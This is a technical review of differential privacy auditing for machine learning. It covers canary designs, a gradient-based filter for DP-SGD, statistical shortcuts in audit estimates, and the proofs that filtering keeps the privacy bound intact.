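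(u₁ · g(z))² + … + (uₘ · g(z))² + max(C − ‖g(z)‖, 0)²

Here g(z) is the canary's gradient, and u₁ to uₘ are clipped updates that the rogue user simulated from public data. Minimising the squared dot products pushes the gradient towards being orthogonal to these updates. The last term penalises a norm below the clipping bound C but is zero once the norm reaches C, so the optimisation makes the gradient unusual in direction without pushing its norm above C.

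With a clipping norm of C = 1, the attack's accuracy fell sharply when Maddock and colleagues raised the target gradient norm above about 50. The optimiser could still produce gradients that large, but only by losing orthogonality, and clipping would have removed the extra size.

In a test with 64 participants per round, each holding one CIFAR-10 image, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.006 without noise, so the canary was almost perfectly orthogonal to updates it had not been designed on. With noise of σ = 0.423, the standard deviation was 0.478, close to the ideal. In more realistic federated training, the audited privacy loss was still well below the bound, at about 6 for a face-image classifier with a theoretical ε of 50.

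Nasr and colleagues built a similar canary by changing the pixels of a real image to make the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average genuine gradient as close to zero as possible. When the auditor could see every update, this canary gave much tighter audits than blank, mislabelled or adversarial images. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the method does not constrain the size of the canary's gradient.

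Being orthogonal to the average gradient is a weaker condition than being orthogonal to each gradient. In the example above, the dot products of 0.3 and −0.3 average to zero over many steps but not within one. Maddock and colleagues tried both versions on face images, and the version that used individual updates was consistently more accurate.

The auditor's test depends on knowing the reference direction c, which a filter does not have. Orthogonality alone may not be suspicious, since two random directions in a million-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.001.

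### Gradients inserted directly

With a gradient-space canary, the auditor can choose the gradient's shape freely. Nasr and colleagues compared their "Dirac" canary, a gradient with only one nonzero entry, with a gradient whose entries are all equal and one whose entries come from a normal distribution. They scaled all three to norm C. The table shows how these gradients would score for a model with a million parameters and C = 1.

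| Canary gradient | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirac (one non-zero entry) | 1 | 1 | about 1,000,000 |
| Constant (all entries equal) | 1 | 0.001 | undefined |
| Random (normal entries) | 1 | about 0.005 | about 3 |

The Dirac canary gave slightly better audits than the others, and moving its non-zero entry to a new position at each step made little difference. An auditor could therefore use a canary without the Dirac canary's extreme L-infinity norm and get nearly as good an audit. All three canaries have the same L2 norm as any genuine gradient that clipping has shrunk.

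Random gradients work as canaries because in high dimensions they are nearly orthogonal to any fixed vector and to each other. In *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML*, Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues (2023) used this property to plant many canaries in one model and test for each separately. In their experiments on clothing images and shopping records, an audit with 16 random-gradient canaries needed, on average, about a third as many training runs as an audit with one.

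### Directions that genuine data rarely use

Jagielski and colleagues introduced ClipBKD in their 2020 audit of DP-SGD. Pillutla and colleagues describe its canary as the last singular vector of the genuine inputs, the direction along which those inputs have the smallest total squared dot product. This is roughly the direction in which the inputs vary least.

In a linear classifier, the gradient on an input x is (p − y)xᵀ, where p − y is the prediction error. The dot product of two such gradients is the dot product of their prediction errors times the dot product of their inputs, so orthogonal inputs give orthogonal gradients. Suppose the genuine inputs are (10, 0.1), (8, −0.1) and (9, 0). ClipBKD places its canary along the direction of least variance, which here is almost exactly (0, 1). A canary at (0, 9) has an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.0125 with each genuine input. Its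 norm of 9 is typical of the data, so with the same prediction error its gradient would be about as large as a genuine one. The gradient of a ClipBKD canary is therefore unusual in its direction, while its size depends on how the auditor scales and labels the canary.

Influence functions help explain why such a canary leaves a strong trace. They estimate how much adding or removing one example changes the trained model. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, define the influence of example z′ on the loss of example z as

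I(z, z′) = g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z′)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If H were the identity matrix, an example's influence on itself would be its squared gradient norm, and the influence of one example on another would be the dot product of their gradients. In practice, H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the genuine data barely constrain the model.

In linear regression on the three inputs above, canaries at (0, 9) and (9, 0) with equal prediction errors have equally large gradients, so a ranking by gradient norm would not separate them. But the self-influence of the first is 12,250 times as high, because the genuine inputs contain almost no information about the weight on the second feature and the first canary largely determines it.

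Dagréou and colleagues use influence to design canaries for audits that need only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries, includes each in the training data with a probability of one half, trains a single model and guesses which ones were included. If two canaries are similar, including one can lower the loss on the other and make the guess less reliable. Their method, IBIS, starts with training examples that have a high influence on themselves and a low influence on each other. It then adjusts them to be more detectable while keeping their internal representations close to orthogonal.

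Two related methods optimise canaries to be detectable after training, without this requirement. Boglioni and colleagues (2025) create metagradient canaries by differentiating through the whole training process to find how changing each canary would affect the result. OptiFluence, by Yaghini and colleagues (2026), selects a starting example by its influence and then optimises that single canary for audits with many training runs. Dagréou and colleagues report that IBIS gave higher leakage estimates than earlier methods in one-run audits of image classifiers, with up to a hundred times less computation. None of these methods directly optimises for a large gradient norm, though examples with high self-influence will often have one.

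### Canaries that resemble real data

*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest direct comparison of canary and genuine gradient norms. In the attack, someone tries to find out whether a model was trained on a particular person's writing. The attacker has some of that person's other texts, but not the ones used in training, and checks whether training made those other texts more probable.

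They created each canary user by copying a short phrase from one of a real user's documents and inserting it into every document by that user. They made 180 canary users, with phrases of 1 to 100 tokens, for datasets of Reddit comments and news articles. In the news data, a "user" is a website. They then fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small language model, on each dataset.

They measured the attack by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random user whose data was in training above one whose data was not. Guessing gives 50%. A five-token phrase raised the AUROC from 63% to 69% on news, and a ten-token phrase raised it from 56% to 65% on Reddit. Yet they found the distributions of gradient norms for canary and real examples "nearly indistinguishable". Clipping gradients had no effect on the attack, whether they clipped each example's gradient or the whole batch's.

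The leak seems to come from repetition. A five-token phrase is a small part of a long document, so it may add little to the document's gradient, but it pushes the model in the same direction in every document that contains it, as a repeated backdoor trigger does. When Kandpal and colleagues reduced each canary user's contribution from 100 news documents to 5, the AUROC fell from 77% to almost chance. A real person with a distinctive email signature could be exposed in the same way. The comparison covers only the size of the gradients, so it doesn't test whether their directions would reveal the canaries.

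In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) designed pairs of examples with gradients of similar size and opposite direction. They were studying a different privacy question, in which the attacker knows that someone's record is in the data but not what it contains. They therefore trained some models on a record z and others on a replacement z′, then tried to infer which one a given model was trained on.

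In the gradient-space version, both gradients are zero except in one entry, which is C for z and −C for z′. For that entry, the auditor picks the parameter that moved least in a trial run without the canary. The dot product of z's gradient with itself is C², and with z′'s gradient it is −C². The difference is 2C², twice the gap between including a canary and leaving it out. Both gradients have norm C, so ranking by norm can't separate them, although both would stand out under the L-infinity norm.

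To make a pair of actual inputs, the auditor starts with a genuine image that a reference model is unsure about. The auditor then adjusts the pixels of a replacement with the same label to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, g and g′, and minimising it pushes them in opposite directions. The second is the mean squared difference between them, which Pradhan and colleagues include to keep the gradients' sizes similar so that the model treats the canary as legitimate data.

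The second term discourages a canary with a much larger gradient than the original, but it doesn't force the two norms to match. The total squared difference between the gradients is ‖g‖² + ‖g′‖² − 2g · g′. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the last part adds to the total, and shrinking g′ always reduces it.

Another of their designs leaves the image unaltered. The auditor searches a set of unused natural images for the one whose gradient has the lowest cosine similarity with the original's. When they fine-tuned the last layer of a pretrained network on 500 CIFAR-10 images, every design leaked more than the usual privacy bound allows at high sampling rates. The guarantee still held, because the usual bound covers adding or removing a record, and the bound for swapping records is looser. The input canaries were weaker on a network trained from scratch on shopping records, where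 only the gradient-space pair exceeded the usual bound.

### Canaries for language models

A common canary for language models is a string of random tokens. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) obtained much stronger audits by adding a single token to a passage of ordinary text. They tried the rarest tokens in the training data, tokens that rarely follow the preceding one, and tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Their audits measured leakage rather than gradients. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, an auditor who wrongly flagged 1% of the other examples could identify 49.6% of their canaries, compared with 4.2% of earlier canaries.

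Gradient size at the last layer is unlikely to explain the difference. The prediction error hardly grows once the model is confidently wrong, so it is practically the same for a token with probability 10⁻⁵ as for one with 10⁻⁹. The features h come from the preceding text and don't depend on the token. A filter based on the last-layer gradient norm at that position would therefore give a random token and an extremely rare one almost the same score.

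Direction is a more plausible explanation. The last layer has one row of weights per token, and the gradient for token k's row is (p_k − y_k)h. For a canary ending in token k, this is close to −h and accounts for at least half of the squared norm of the gradient at that position. Genuine text that never contains token k barely affects that row, because p_k is tiny and y_k is zero. If fine-tuning updates the last layer, the canary therefore changes weights that few other examples change much. If token k is more common, many genuine texts also update its row, which may obscure the canary's effect.

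A stranger canary isn't always easier to memorise. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate canaries at a high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. Temperature T divides the raw scores before the softmax, so if two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1, they have 75% and 25% at T = 2. As T grows, the text approaches a string of random tokens. At intermediate temperatures, it is unusual but still has some grammar and meaning.

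They fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 model on Enron emails, with 3,000 canaries included in the training data and 3,000 similar ones held back for comparison. The auditor scored each canary by how much fine-tuning had raised its log-probability. In a second test, the auditor gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and checked whether it could produce the next 10.

High-temperature text leaked considerably more than the baselines, which included random tokens, real emails, and a pair of rare tokens repeated 30 times, when Mitchell and colleagues trained the model with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that uses relatively few computing resources. The most memorable canaries were more random when the adapter had a higher rank, and so more capacity. They were less random for the completion test than for membership inference.

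The mathematics of the adapter may explain this. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where A has only r rows and B has only r columns. If G is the gradient W would have if it were trained, the gradient for B is GAᵀ. Each row of G therefore affects B's gradient only through its dot products with the r rows of A. In a layer with 4,000 inputs and an adapter of rank 8, this reduces each row from 4,000 numbers to 8. A canary may have a very large gradient with respect to W and still hardly change the model, because most of that gradient lies in directions the adapter can't use.

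The two language-model studies also differ in how much the model has to memorise. For Panda and colleagues' canary, it has to learn one surprising association at the end of an ordinary passage, but for a random string of 60 tokens it has to learn dozens of unrelated ones. Each random token may produce a large gradient at its own position, yet a low-rank adapter may not have the capacity to learn them all.

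## Removing high-gradient examples during private training

Modi and colleagues built a gradient filter into DP-SGD. The filter reuses the per-example gradients that DP-SGD already computes for clipping, and repeatedly drops the highest-scoring examples during training. They then audited the resulting models to see whether a canary still left a detectable trace.

### The algorithm

The filter adds these steps to DP-SGD.

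1. Whenever an example enters a batch, the trainer computes its score from the current model and records it, overwriting any earlier score. The default score is the L-infinity norm of the gradient.
2. At the end of each epoch, the trainer groups the remaining examples by label and ranks each class by recorded score.
3. The trainer drops the top k examples in every class for the rest of training.
4. A dropped example can still come up in later batches, but the trainer replaces its gradient with zero. The noise and the divisor stay the same.

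An example's score may depend on other examples only through their effect on the model. The trainer could not, for instance, score a gradient by its distance from the batch average. Modi and colleagues need this restriction to prove that filtering leaves the theoretical privacy bound unchanged.

The rule has no threshold for what counts as extreme, so with k = 5 and ten classes, it drops 50 examples per epoch even if none were planted. Over 100 epochs, it drops 5,000 examples. If the data contains a single canary, at least 4,999 of those are genuine.

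The filter also can't stop a canary from influencing the model at least once, because the trainer scores an example in the same step that uses its gradient. It can prevent repeated influence, though. An example enters one batch per epoch on average, so a canary dropped after the first epoch contributes about once instead of about 100 times. Sampling is random, so roughly 37% of examples miss any given epoch. These keep their old score, or a score of zero if they have never been sampled, so the ranking mixes scores from different stages of training.

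### Ranking within classes

Some classes have larger gradients than others. Suppose handwritten ones mostly score between 0.1 and 0.3, eights score between 0.5 and 2, and a canary labelled "1" scores 0.9. Removing the highest-scoring examples from the whole dataset would drop every eight above 0.9 before the canary. Ranking examples within each class compares the canary only with the ones, so it ranks first.

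The drawback is that every class loses the same number of examples regardless of its size. At five per epoch, a class with 200 examples would be gone after 40 epochs. This problem didn't arise in the experiments because the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are equal or nearly equal in size.

Modi and colleagues chose to rank within classes partly because earlier work on backdoors had found poisoned examples easier to spot when compared with others in their class. They also tried ranking all of MNIST together, with a blank image as the canary. Dropping the top 10 images per epoch brought the audited privacy loss to zero, with a test accuracy of 98.4%. Dropping 25 or 50 gave audited losses of 0.015 and 0.09 and lower accuracy. The 10-image version discards 1,000 images in total, a fifth as many as the default. They note, however, that it worked for blank canaries once they had changed the scoring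 function, and MNIST is too balanced and too easy to show when a global ranking would fail.

### The experiments

Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, the experiments used Purchase100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes. Each record is a list of ones and zeros showing which items a customer bought. The image models were small convolutional networks, except in some CIFAR-10 runs, which used a larger 16-layer network. The model for the shopping records was a three-layer network.

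Most runs had a theoretical bound of ε = 10 with δ = 0.00001 and lasted 100 epochs. For each audit, Modi and colleagues trained 400 models, half of them with the canary. All runs in an experiment started from the same random parameters, which removed one source of variation that could have hidden the canary's effect. The auditor could plant only real inputs and saw only the final model.

On the image datasets, the filter dropped five examples per class per epoch, which totals 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10. On Purchase100, it dropped one per class per epoch, or 6.5% of the data. Modi and colleagues describe these numbers as arbitrary, apart from a ceiling of about 10% of the data.

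### Audited loss with a single canary

The table gives their main results for the small image networks at a theoretical bound of 10.

| Dataset | Canary | Audited loss, no filter | Audited loss, filter | Test accuracy, no filter | Test accuracy, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Blank | 3.71 | 0 | 98.64% | 97.89% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 3.03 | 0 | 98.57% | 97.78% |
| MNIST | Mislabelled | 2.45 | 0.69 | 98.64% | 97.89% |
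| MNIST | ClipBKD | 3.46 | 0 | 98.60% | 97.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 1.14 | 0.07 | 70.75% | 70.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mislabelled | 0.47 | 0 | 71.37% | 70.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | ClipBKD | 2.93 | 0 | 71.02% | 70.86% |

The audited loss fell in every row, usually to zero. A zero means that the auditor found no statistically convincing trace of the canary, which doesn't prove that there was none. The exception was the mislabelled MNIST digit, whose audited loss fell from 2.45 without the filter to 0.69 with it. A loss of 2.45 corresponds to some outcome being about 12 times as likely with the canary as without it, and 0.69 corresponds to a factor of two. A mislabelled digit is an ordinary image apart from its label, so its gradient may be spread over the network's weights much like those of genuine digits that the model gets wrong.

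The ClipBKD results are more surprising because that canary is designed to be unusual in direction, and its gradient doesn't have to be large. The L-infinity norm depends on how concentrated a gradient is as well as on its size, which may be why the filter removed the canary in time.

Stronger audits than these exist. At the same theoretical bound, Annamalai and De Cristofaro obtained 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10 by first training the model on similar data, so that genuine examples had small gradients from the start of private training. When they started from random parameters, as these audits did, they obtained only 3.41 and 0.69. On MNIST, five epochs of pretraining lowered the average clipped gradient norm in the first private step from 1.00 to 0.51.

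It isn't clear how well the filter would work when private training starts from a model already trained on public data, as many trainers do. Genuine examples would have smaller gradients, so the canary would rank higher and the filter might drop it sooner. But each contribution the canary made before then would stand out more clearly in the final model.

### The cost in accuracy

Modi and colleagues compared test accuracy with and without the filter in 25 settings, covering five theoretical bounds from 2 to 10. With the filter, accuracy fell by less than 1.4 percentage points in 24 of the settings, and it rose slightly for the larger CIFAR-10 network at the three lowest bounds.

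A small drop in accuracy matters more when accuracy is already high. On MNIST at a bound of 10, accuracy fell from 98.64% to 97.89%, so the model made about 55% more mistakes.

The exception was Purchase100 at a bound of 10, where test accuracy fell from 87.69% to 83.11%. Training accuracy fell by about the same amount. At bounds of 4 and 8 on the same dataset, the filter made no difference to two decimal places. Modi and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be too simple, or that a model trained with less noise may be more sensitive to losing a few examples, but did not test either explanation.

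### Five hundred canaries

An attacker who poisons a dataset normally plants many examples, so a test with one canary provides little evidence about poisoning. In a harder test, Modi and colleagues added 500 mislabelled images to CIFAR-10.

They measured the effect on the whole group by comparing models trained with all 500 canaries to models trained with none. The audited loss fell only from 3.54 to 2.67. These figures are not comparable with those for single canaries, because the theoretical limit is far looser for a group of 500 than for one example, but they show that most of the detectable trace remained.

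The cap on removals partly explains this. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, there are about 50 canaries in each class, and a filter that drops five images per class per epoch needs at least ten epochs to remove them all, even with a perfect ranking. The canaries not yet removed keep contributing to the model, and their gradients shrink as the model learns them. Genuine images that are hard to classify can also take up some of the five removals. Even if the filter caught all 500 canaries, they would make up only a tenth of the 5,000 images it dropped.

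The auditor scored each model by its highest loss on any of the 500 canaries, which may also understate what remained. In a filtered model, the canary with the highest loss is probably one that the filter dropped early, so the score may hardly reflect how well the model learned any canaries that the filter missed. An average over all the canaries might reveal more.

In a second test with 500 mislabelled images, Modi and colleagues used an audit that needs only one training run. The filter removed about 75% of the canaries and lowered the audited loss from 0.20 to 0.10. One-run audits produce low estimates even without a filter, so a filter has little room to lower them.

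### Comparing scores

Modi and colleagues also ran the filter on CIFAR-10 with ten different scores, keeping everything else the same. Test accuracy stayed between 70.5% and 71.1%.

| Score | Audited loss with filter |
|---|---|
| L-infinity norm, clipped or unclipped | 0 |
| Kurtosis of the unclipped gradient | 0 |
| Prediction entropy | 0.25 |
| Cosine similarity to the model's overall movement | 1.11 |
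| Prediction margin | 1.11 |
| Variability under random projections | 1.18 |
| L2 norm, unclipped | 1.19 |
| Directional uniqueness | 1.20 |
| L2 norm, clipped | 1.37 |

L2 did little better without clipping, so the ties that clipping can create between norms don't explain its poor result. L-infinity and kurtosis, the scores that reached zero, both depend on how concentrated a gradient is. If the canary was a blank image, as in most of the paper's other CIFAR-10 tests, that would explain their success, because the first layer's weights contribute nothing to a blank image's gradient. It would also explain why entropy came next, since a model is likely to be unsure about such an image.

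A different canary could therefore produce a different order. A photograph with a wrong label would have a high prediction margin, and its gradient might not be concentrated. This comparison doesn't show that L-infinity is generally the best score for finding an unknown planted example.

Modi and colleagues conclude that the filter consistently found and removed the canary with every score they used. If so, an audited loss above 1 would mean that it often removed the canary too late, or that the estimates are too noisy to rank the scores.

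### Filtering less often and blending canaries

Another CIFAR-10 experiment with a blank canary varied how often the filter ran. The audited loss was 0.43 when it ran after every epoch, and 1.21, 1.39 and 1.19 when it ran every 5, 10 and 20 epochs. Modi and colleagues recommend frequent filtering on this basis. However, a filter that runs every 20 epochs also removes only 250 images in total, compared with 5,000 when it runs every epoch, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of filtering late from the effect of removing fewer examples.

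Varying k while filtering every epoch comes closer to separating them. With k from 1 to 5, the audited losses were 0.44, 0.52, 0.43, 0.12 and 0.36, with no steady trend. The filter that dropped 1,000 images left about as much detectable leakage as the one that dropped 3,000. This would be consistent with a canary that ranks near the top of its class from the start, in which case the extra removals discard genuine data with little benefit.

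They also blended a blank image with a mislabelled one in five proportions to test whether the filter's effectiveness depends on how strange the canary looks. On CIFAR-10, the audited loss ranged from 0.30 to 0.73 without the filter. With the filter, it was zero for four of the blends and 0.11 for the other. On MNIST, the loss for every blend was about 2.5 without the filter and between 0.58 and 0.71 with it.

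The MNIST half of this experiment may not have tested a blank image. The appendix gives seven further estimates for each canary without the filter. At the supposedly blank end of the scale, all seven match those of the separate mislabelled canary to three decimal places, and none matches those of the blank canary used elsewhere. The main audited loss for that blank canary is 3.71, compared with 2.45 for the supposedly blank one here.

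### Repeated runs disagree

Comparing the tables gives a rough check on how repeatable the audits are. Several tables appear to include the same CIFAR-10 configuration (small network, blank canary, L-infinity score, five images per class, filtering every epoch). Its audited loss is 0 in the blending experiment, and apparently also in the comparison of scores, but 0.36 in the test of k values and 0.43 in the timing test.

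Without the filter, the blending experiment gives 0.46 for a blank CIFAR-10 canary. The results for one filtered configuration therefore vary by almost as much as the filter's apparent effect. Several filtered results are higher than 0.46, including those for most of the alternative scores and for filtering every five epochs or less often. These filters may have made the leak worse, but chance is at least as likely an explanation.

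Other audits have varied this much. Annamalai and De Cristofaro repeated their MNIST audit five times with 200 models each. The results averaged 6.48, but one reached 8.28. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, repeated an audit of a different image classifier 16 times with 1,000 models each. At a theoretical bound of 1, the results averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.24. A single CIFAR-10 audit with 400 models therefore can't reliably distinguish 0 from 0.4.

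The audited loss rose after filtering in three settings with lower theoretical bounds, and Modi and colleagues give the same explanation for these increases. In two of the settings, on MNIST and Purchase100, the confidence intervals with and without the filter overlapped.

### Choosing the threshold on the same models

The figures so far also depend on two statistical shortcuts that are common in privacy auditing. The auditor guesses that the canary was present when the loss is below a threshold. The first shortcut is to try many thresholds on the 400 models and report the one that gives the highest audited privacy loss. Some thresholds do well by luck, and the usual confidence interval doesn't account for this selection. Nasr and colleagues, who also use this shortcut, call the resulting bound "technically not valid".

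An auditor can avoid the problem by using some of the models to choose the threshold and the rest to calculate the audited loss, or by widening the confidence intervals to cover every threshold tried.

Dorseuil and colleagues measured how often the supposed lower bound exceeded the true value, using simulations where they knew that value. They drew scores from two normal distributions and ran 10,000 audits in each setting. At 95% confidence, the bound should be too high in at most 5% of audits. It was too high in up to 19.4% of audits with 10,000 scores from each distribution, and in up to 9% with 1,000. With only 100 from each, the rate stayed below 5% because the confidence intervals were wide enough to compensate for the error.

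The audits of the filter used 200 models on each side, which is towards the safer end of this range. The simulations suggest that this shortcut alone would not have made false alarms much more common than claimed, but it can still raise the estimates considerably. When Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated five earlier audits that had used the shortcut, the best valid method gave estimates 5% to 93% lower, with the largest reductions where the theoretical bound was small. Part of that reduction arises because the valid methods are too conservative, since their estimates exceeded the true value less than 0.5% of the time in the simulations.

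### Assuming a Gaussian curve

The second shortcut usually has a larger effect. Lowering the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and the auditor assumes that the two error rates trade off as they would for two normal distributions with the same spread, whose means are μ standard deviations apart. One pair of error rates is then enough to determine the whole curve:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

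Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The auditor computes μ from the upper ends of the confidence intervals for the two error rates, then converts μ into ε with a standard formula.

In the auditing example from the first section, those upper ends were 0.09 for FPR and 0.47 for FNR, and the direct calculation gave an audited loss of about 1.8. With the Gaussian assumption, the same data give a μ of about 1.4, or an ε of about 6.6 at δ = 0.00001. The second estimate is higher because it relies on what the Gaussian curve implies about thresholds with almost no false positives, where 400 models provide next to no evidence.

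When the assumption holds, it saves a lot of computation. In one test where it held, Nasr and colleagues got a tight estimate from 1,000 observations, while the direct method needed 100 million. But Modi and colleagues prove that the assumption can fail when batches are sampled at random during training, or when the auditor sees only the final model. Both conditions apply to their own audits.

The proof uses a single record that enters the computation half the time. Without the record, the output follows a normal distribution with mean 0. With it, the output is an equal mixture of that distribution and one with mean 1. A threshold of 0 gives error rates that imply μ = 0.44, while a threshold of 2 gives μ = 0.66. No single Gaussian curve fits, so the estimate of μ depends on which threshold the auditor uses.

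### The estimates without the shortcuts

Modi and colleagues argue that using both shortcuts makes their filter look as bad as possible, because the shortcuts raise the audited loss of filtered models. But the shortcuts also raise the loss of unfiltered models, which makes the filter's improvement look larger. The appendix reports every audit in several ways, so readers can check this. The next table shows how the estimates for unfiltered models shrink when the auditor uses half of the 400 models to choose the threshold and the other half to calculate the loss.

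| Dataset | Canary | Both shortcuts | Separate models, Gaussian curve | Separate models, no curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Blank | 3.71 | 1.58 | 0.18 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 3.03 | 1.45 | 0.34 |
| MNIST | Mislabelled | 2.45 | 1.58 | 0.15 |
| MNIST | ClipBKD | 3.46 | 1.73 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 1.14 | 0.27 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mislabelled | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ClipBKD | 2.93 | 1.52 | 0.25 |
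| CIFAR-10 | 500 mislabelled | 3.54 | 1.18 | 0.45 |

With the filter, all the single-canary estimates in the last two columns are zero. The effect is therefore fairly consistent in direction, but its size is not established. By the strictest method, three of the seven single canaries left no detectable trace even without the filter, so those audits provide no evidence that the filter helped.

The filter looks worse in the group of 500. With a Gaussian curve, the estimate rises from 1.18 to 1.43 after filtering, and without one it falls only from 0.45 to 0.39. Estimates also depend on how the auditor divides the models. For the mislabelled MNIST digit, choosing the threshold on a quarter of the models instead of half gives estimates of 0.70 without the filter and 0.83 with it.

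The strictest method gives low estimates partly because the samples are small. With 100 models left on each side, even an attack that made no mistakes could certify an audited loss of only about 3.5. When Modi and colleagues repeated the audit of the blank MNIST canary with 1,000 models, the strictest estimate rose from 0.18 to 0.89 without the filter and stayed at zero with it. This is the best statistical evidence that the filter works, though it covers only one easy dataset and one conspicuous canary.

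### Filtering compared with adding noise

A trainer could also reduce leakage by adding more noise, which looks like the better choice on MNIST. A noisier model trained without the filter, at a theoretical bound of 4, had a test accuracy of 98.37%, compared with 97.89% for the filtered model at a bound of 10. When the auditor chose thresholds on separate models, it detected almost no leakage from a blank canary in either case, with estimates of at most 0.01. The noisier model also had a much stronger guarantee for every example in the dataset.

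The same is true of Purchase100. Without the filter, a bound of 4 gave 84.09% accuracy, about one point more than the filtered model at a bound of 10. The unfiltered model was trained with more noise, and none of its estimates with separately chosen thresholds was higher than the filtered model's. The filter also gave the canary little protection on Purchase100, lowering the strictest estimate only from 0.40 to 0.26 at a bound of 10.

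On CIFAR-10, adding enough noise to reduce the bound from 10 to 8 lowered the small network's accuracy from 71.18% to 69.56%, while filtering at a bound of 10 lowered it only to 70.85%. A trainer who can't accept the larger drop in accuracy might reasonably prefer the filter on that dataset, but the theoretical bound would still be 10.

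## Why filtering need not weaken the privacy guarantee

The privacy proof for DP-SGD compares training on two neighbouring datasets, which differ in one example. A filter that looks at the data may drop different examples from each, so the datasets that reach the next training step may differ in many examples. DP-SGD adds only enough noise to mask a difference of one example.

In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem with deduplication, which removes near-copies before training. They added 256 approximate duplicates of one CIFAR-10 image to the dataset. The software removed the duplicates if the original image was present and kept them if it was absent, so adding or removing that one image changed the training data by 256 images. When DP-SGD's bound on privacy loss was 1, 1.5 and 3, their audits found that the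 whole pipeline's loss was at least 7.5, 17 and 22, respectively. The proof for DP-SGD was correct, but it applied to the deduplicated dataset, not the one originally collected.

Modi and colleagues rule out this kind of drift for their filter with two lemmas, one about adding up privacy losses and one about ranking.

### Adding up losses with a filter in between

Proofs for DP-SGD often measure privacy loss by Rényi divergence, which Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, made the basis of a privacy definition. For two distributions P and Q and a number α > 1, it is

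D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical. An algorithm satisfies (α, ρ)-Rényi differential privacy if the divergence between its outputs on any two neighbouring datasets is at most ρ. It also satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = ρ + log(1/δ)/(α − 1). Rényi losses add up, so T steps with a loss of ρ each have a total loss of at most Tρ, even if each step uses the results of earlier ones.

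The composition lemma extends this to training with a filter between steps. Suppose a step A₁ has a loss of at most ρ₁ and releases ω₁, such as a model. A filter F then turns the dataset D into F(D, ω₁), and a step A₂, whose loss is at most ρ₂ for every ω₁, runs on the result. If F maps neighbouring datasets to neighbouring datasets for every ω₁, the whole procedure has a loss of at most ρ₁ + ρ₂.

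The proof holds ω₁ fixed. Both runs then start the second step from the same model and neighbouring datasets, so averaging over that step's output contributes a factor of at most exp((α − 1)ρ₂). This bound holds for every ω₁, so the factor comes out of the average over ω₁, which contributes at most exp((α − 1)ρ₁). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The usual composition proof runs both steps on the same dataset, but the argument doesn't require this. For a full training run, ω₁ stands for everything released so far. Modi and colleagues expect the same reasoning to work for most other methods of privacy accounting.

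### Removing the k highest scores

The ranking lemma shows that dropping the top k examples keeps neighbouring datasets neighbouring. Let D₁ and D₂ be two collections of scores, and let F₁ and F₂ be what remains after removing the k largest from each. If |A∖B| is the number of elements of A that are not in B, then

|F₁∖F₂| + |F₂∖F₁| ≤ |D₁∖D₂| + |D₂∖D₁|

If a dataset's examples have scores {9, 7, 4, 2}, a filter that removes the k = 2 highest leaves {4, 2}. Adding an example that scores 8 gives the neighbouring dataset {9, 8, 7, 4, 2}, from which the filter removes 9 and 8, leaving {7, 4, 2}. The filtered datasets still differ by one example, but it is now the genuine example that scored 7, which stays in training because the filter removed the added example instead.

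In general, suppose the two collections share s scores. Any shared score outside the k largest shared ones has at least k scores ranked above it in both collections, so it isn't removed from either. At least s − k shared scores therefore remain. Since each collection loses exactly k scores, the number of unshared scores in each can't grow.

This displacement explains why filtering leaves the theoretical bound unchanged. After the filter drops the example that scored 8, that example contributes no more gradients, but it still affects the model because it was dropped instead of the example that scored 7, which stays in the training set. The proof must therefore include a privacy loss at every later step. A fixed cutoff that dropped every score above 5 would leave {4, 2} with or without the added example, so the added example would have no further effect.

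### Why scores can't use the rest of the batch

The ranking lemma assumes that an example has the same score in both datasets, given the same model. A gradient norm or prediction margin meets this condition because the trainer can compute it from the example and the released model. A gradient's cosine similarity to the model's overall movement also meets it, because that movement is computed from released models. A score that compares a gradient with earlier gradients is safe if the earlier ones are the example's own or noisy updates, but not if they are other people's raw gradients.

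Scores based on the batch's covariance or principal component fail, because one example can change the scores of all the others. Suppose four examples have the gradients (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −1), and the filter scores each by its absolute dot product with the direction in which the gradients have the largest total squared length. That direction is horizontal, because the horizontal total is 18 and the vertical total is 5, so the scores are 3, 3, 0 and 0. With k = 2, the filter keeps the two examples with the lowest scores, (0, 2) and (0, −1).

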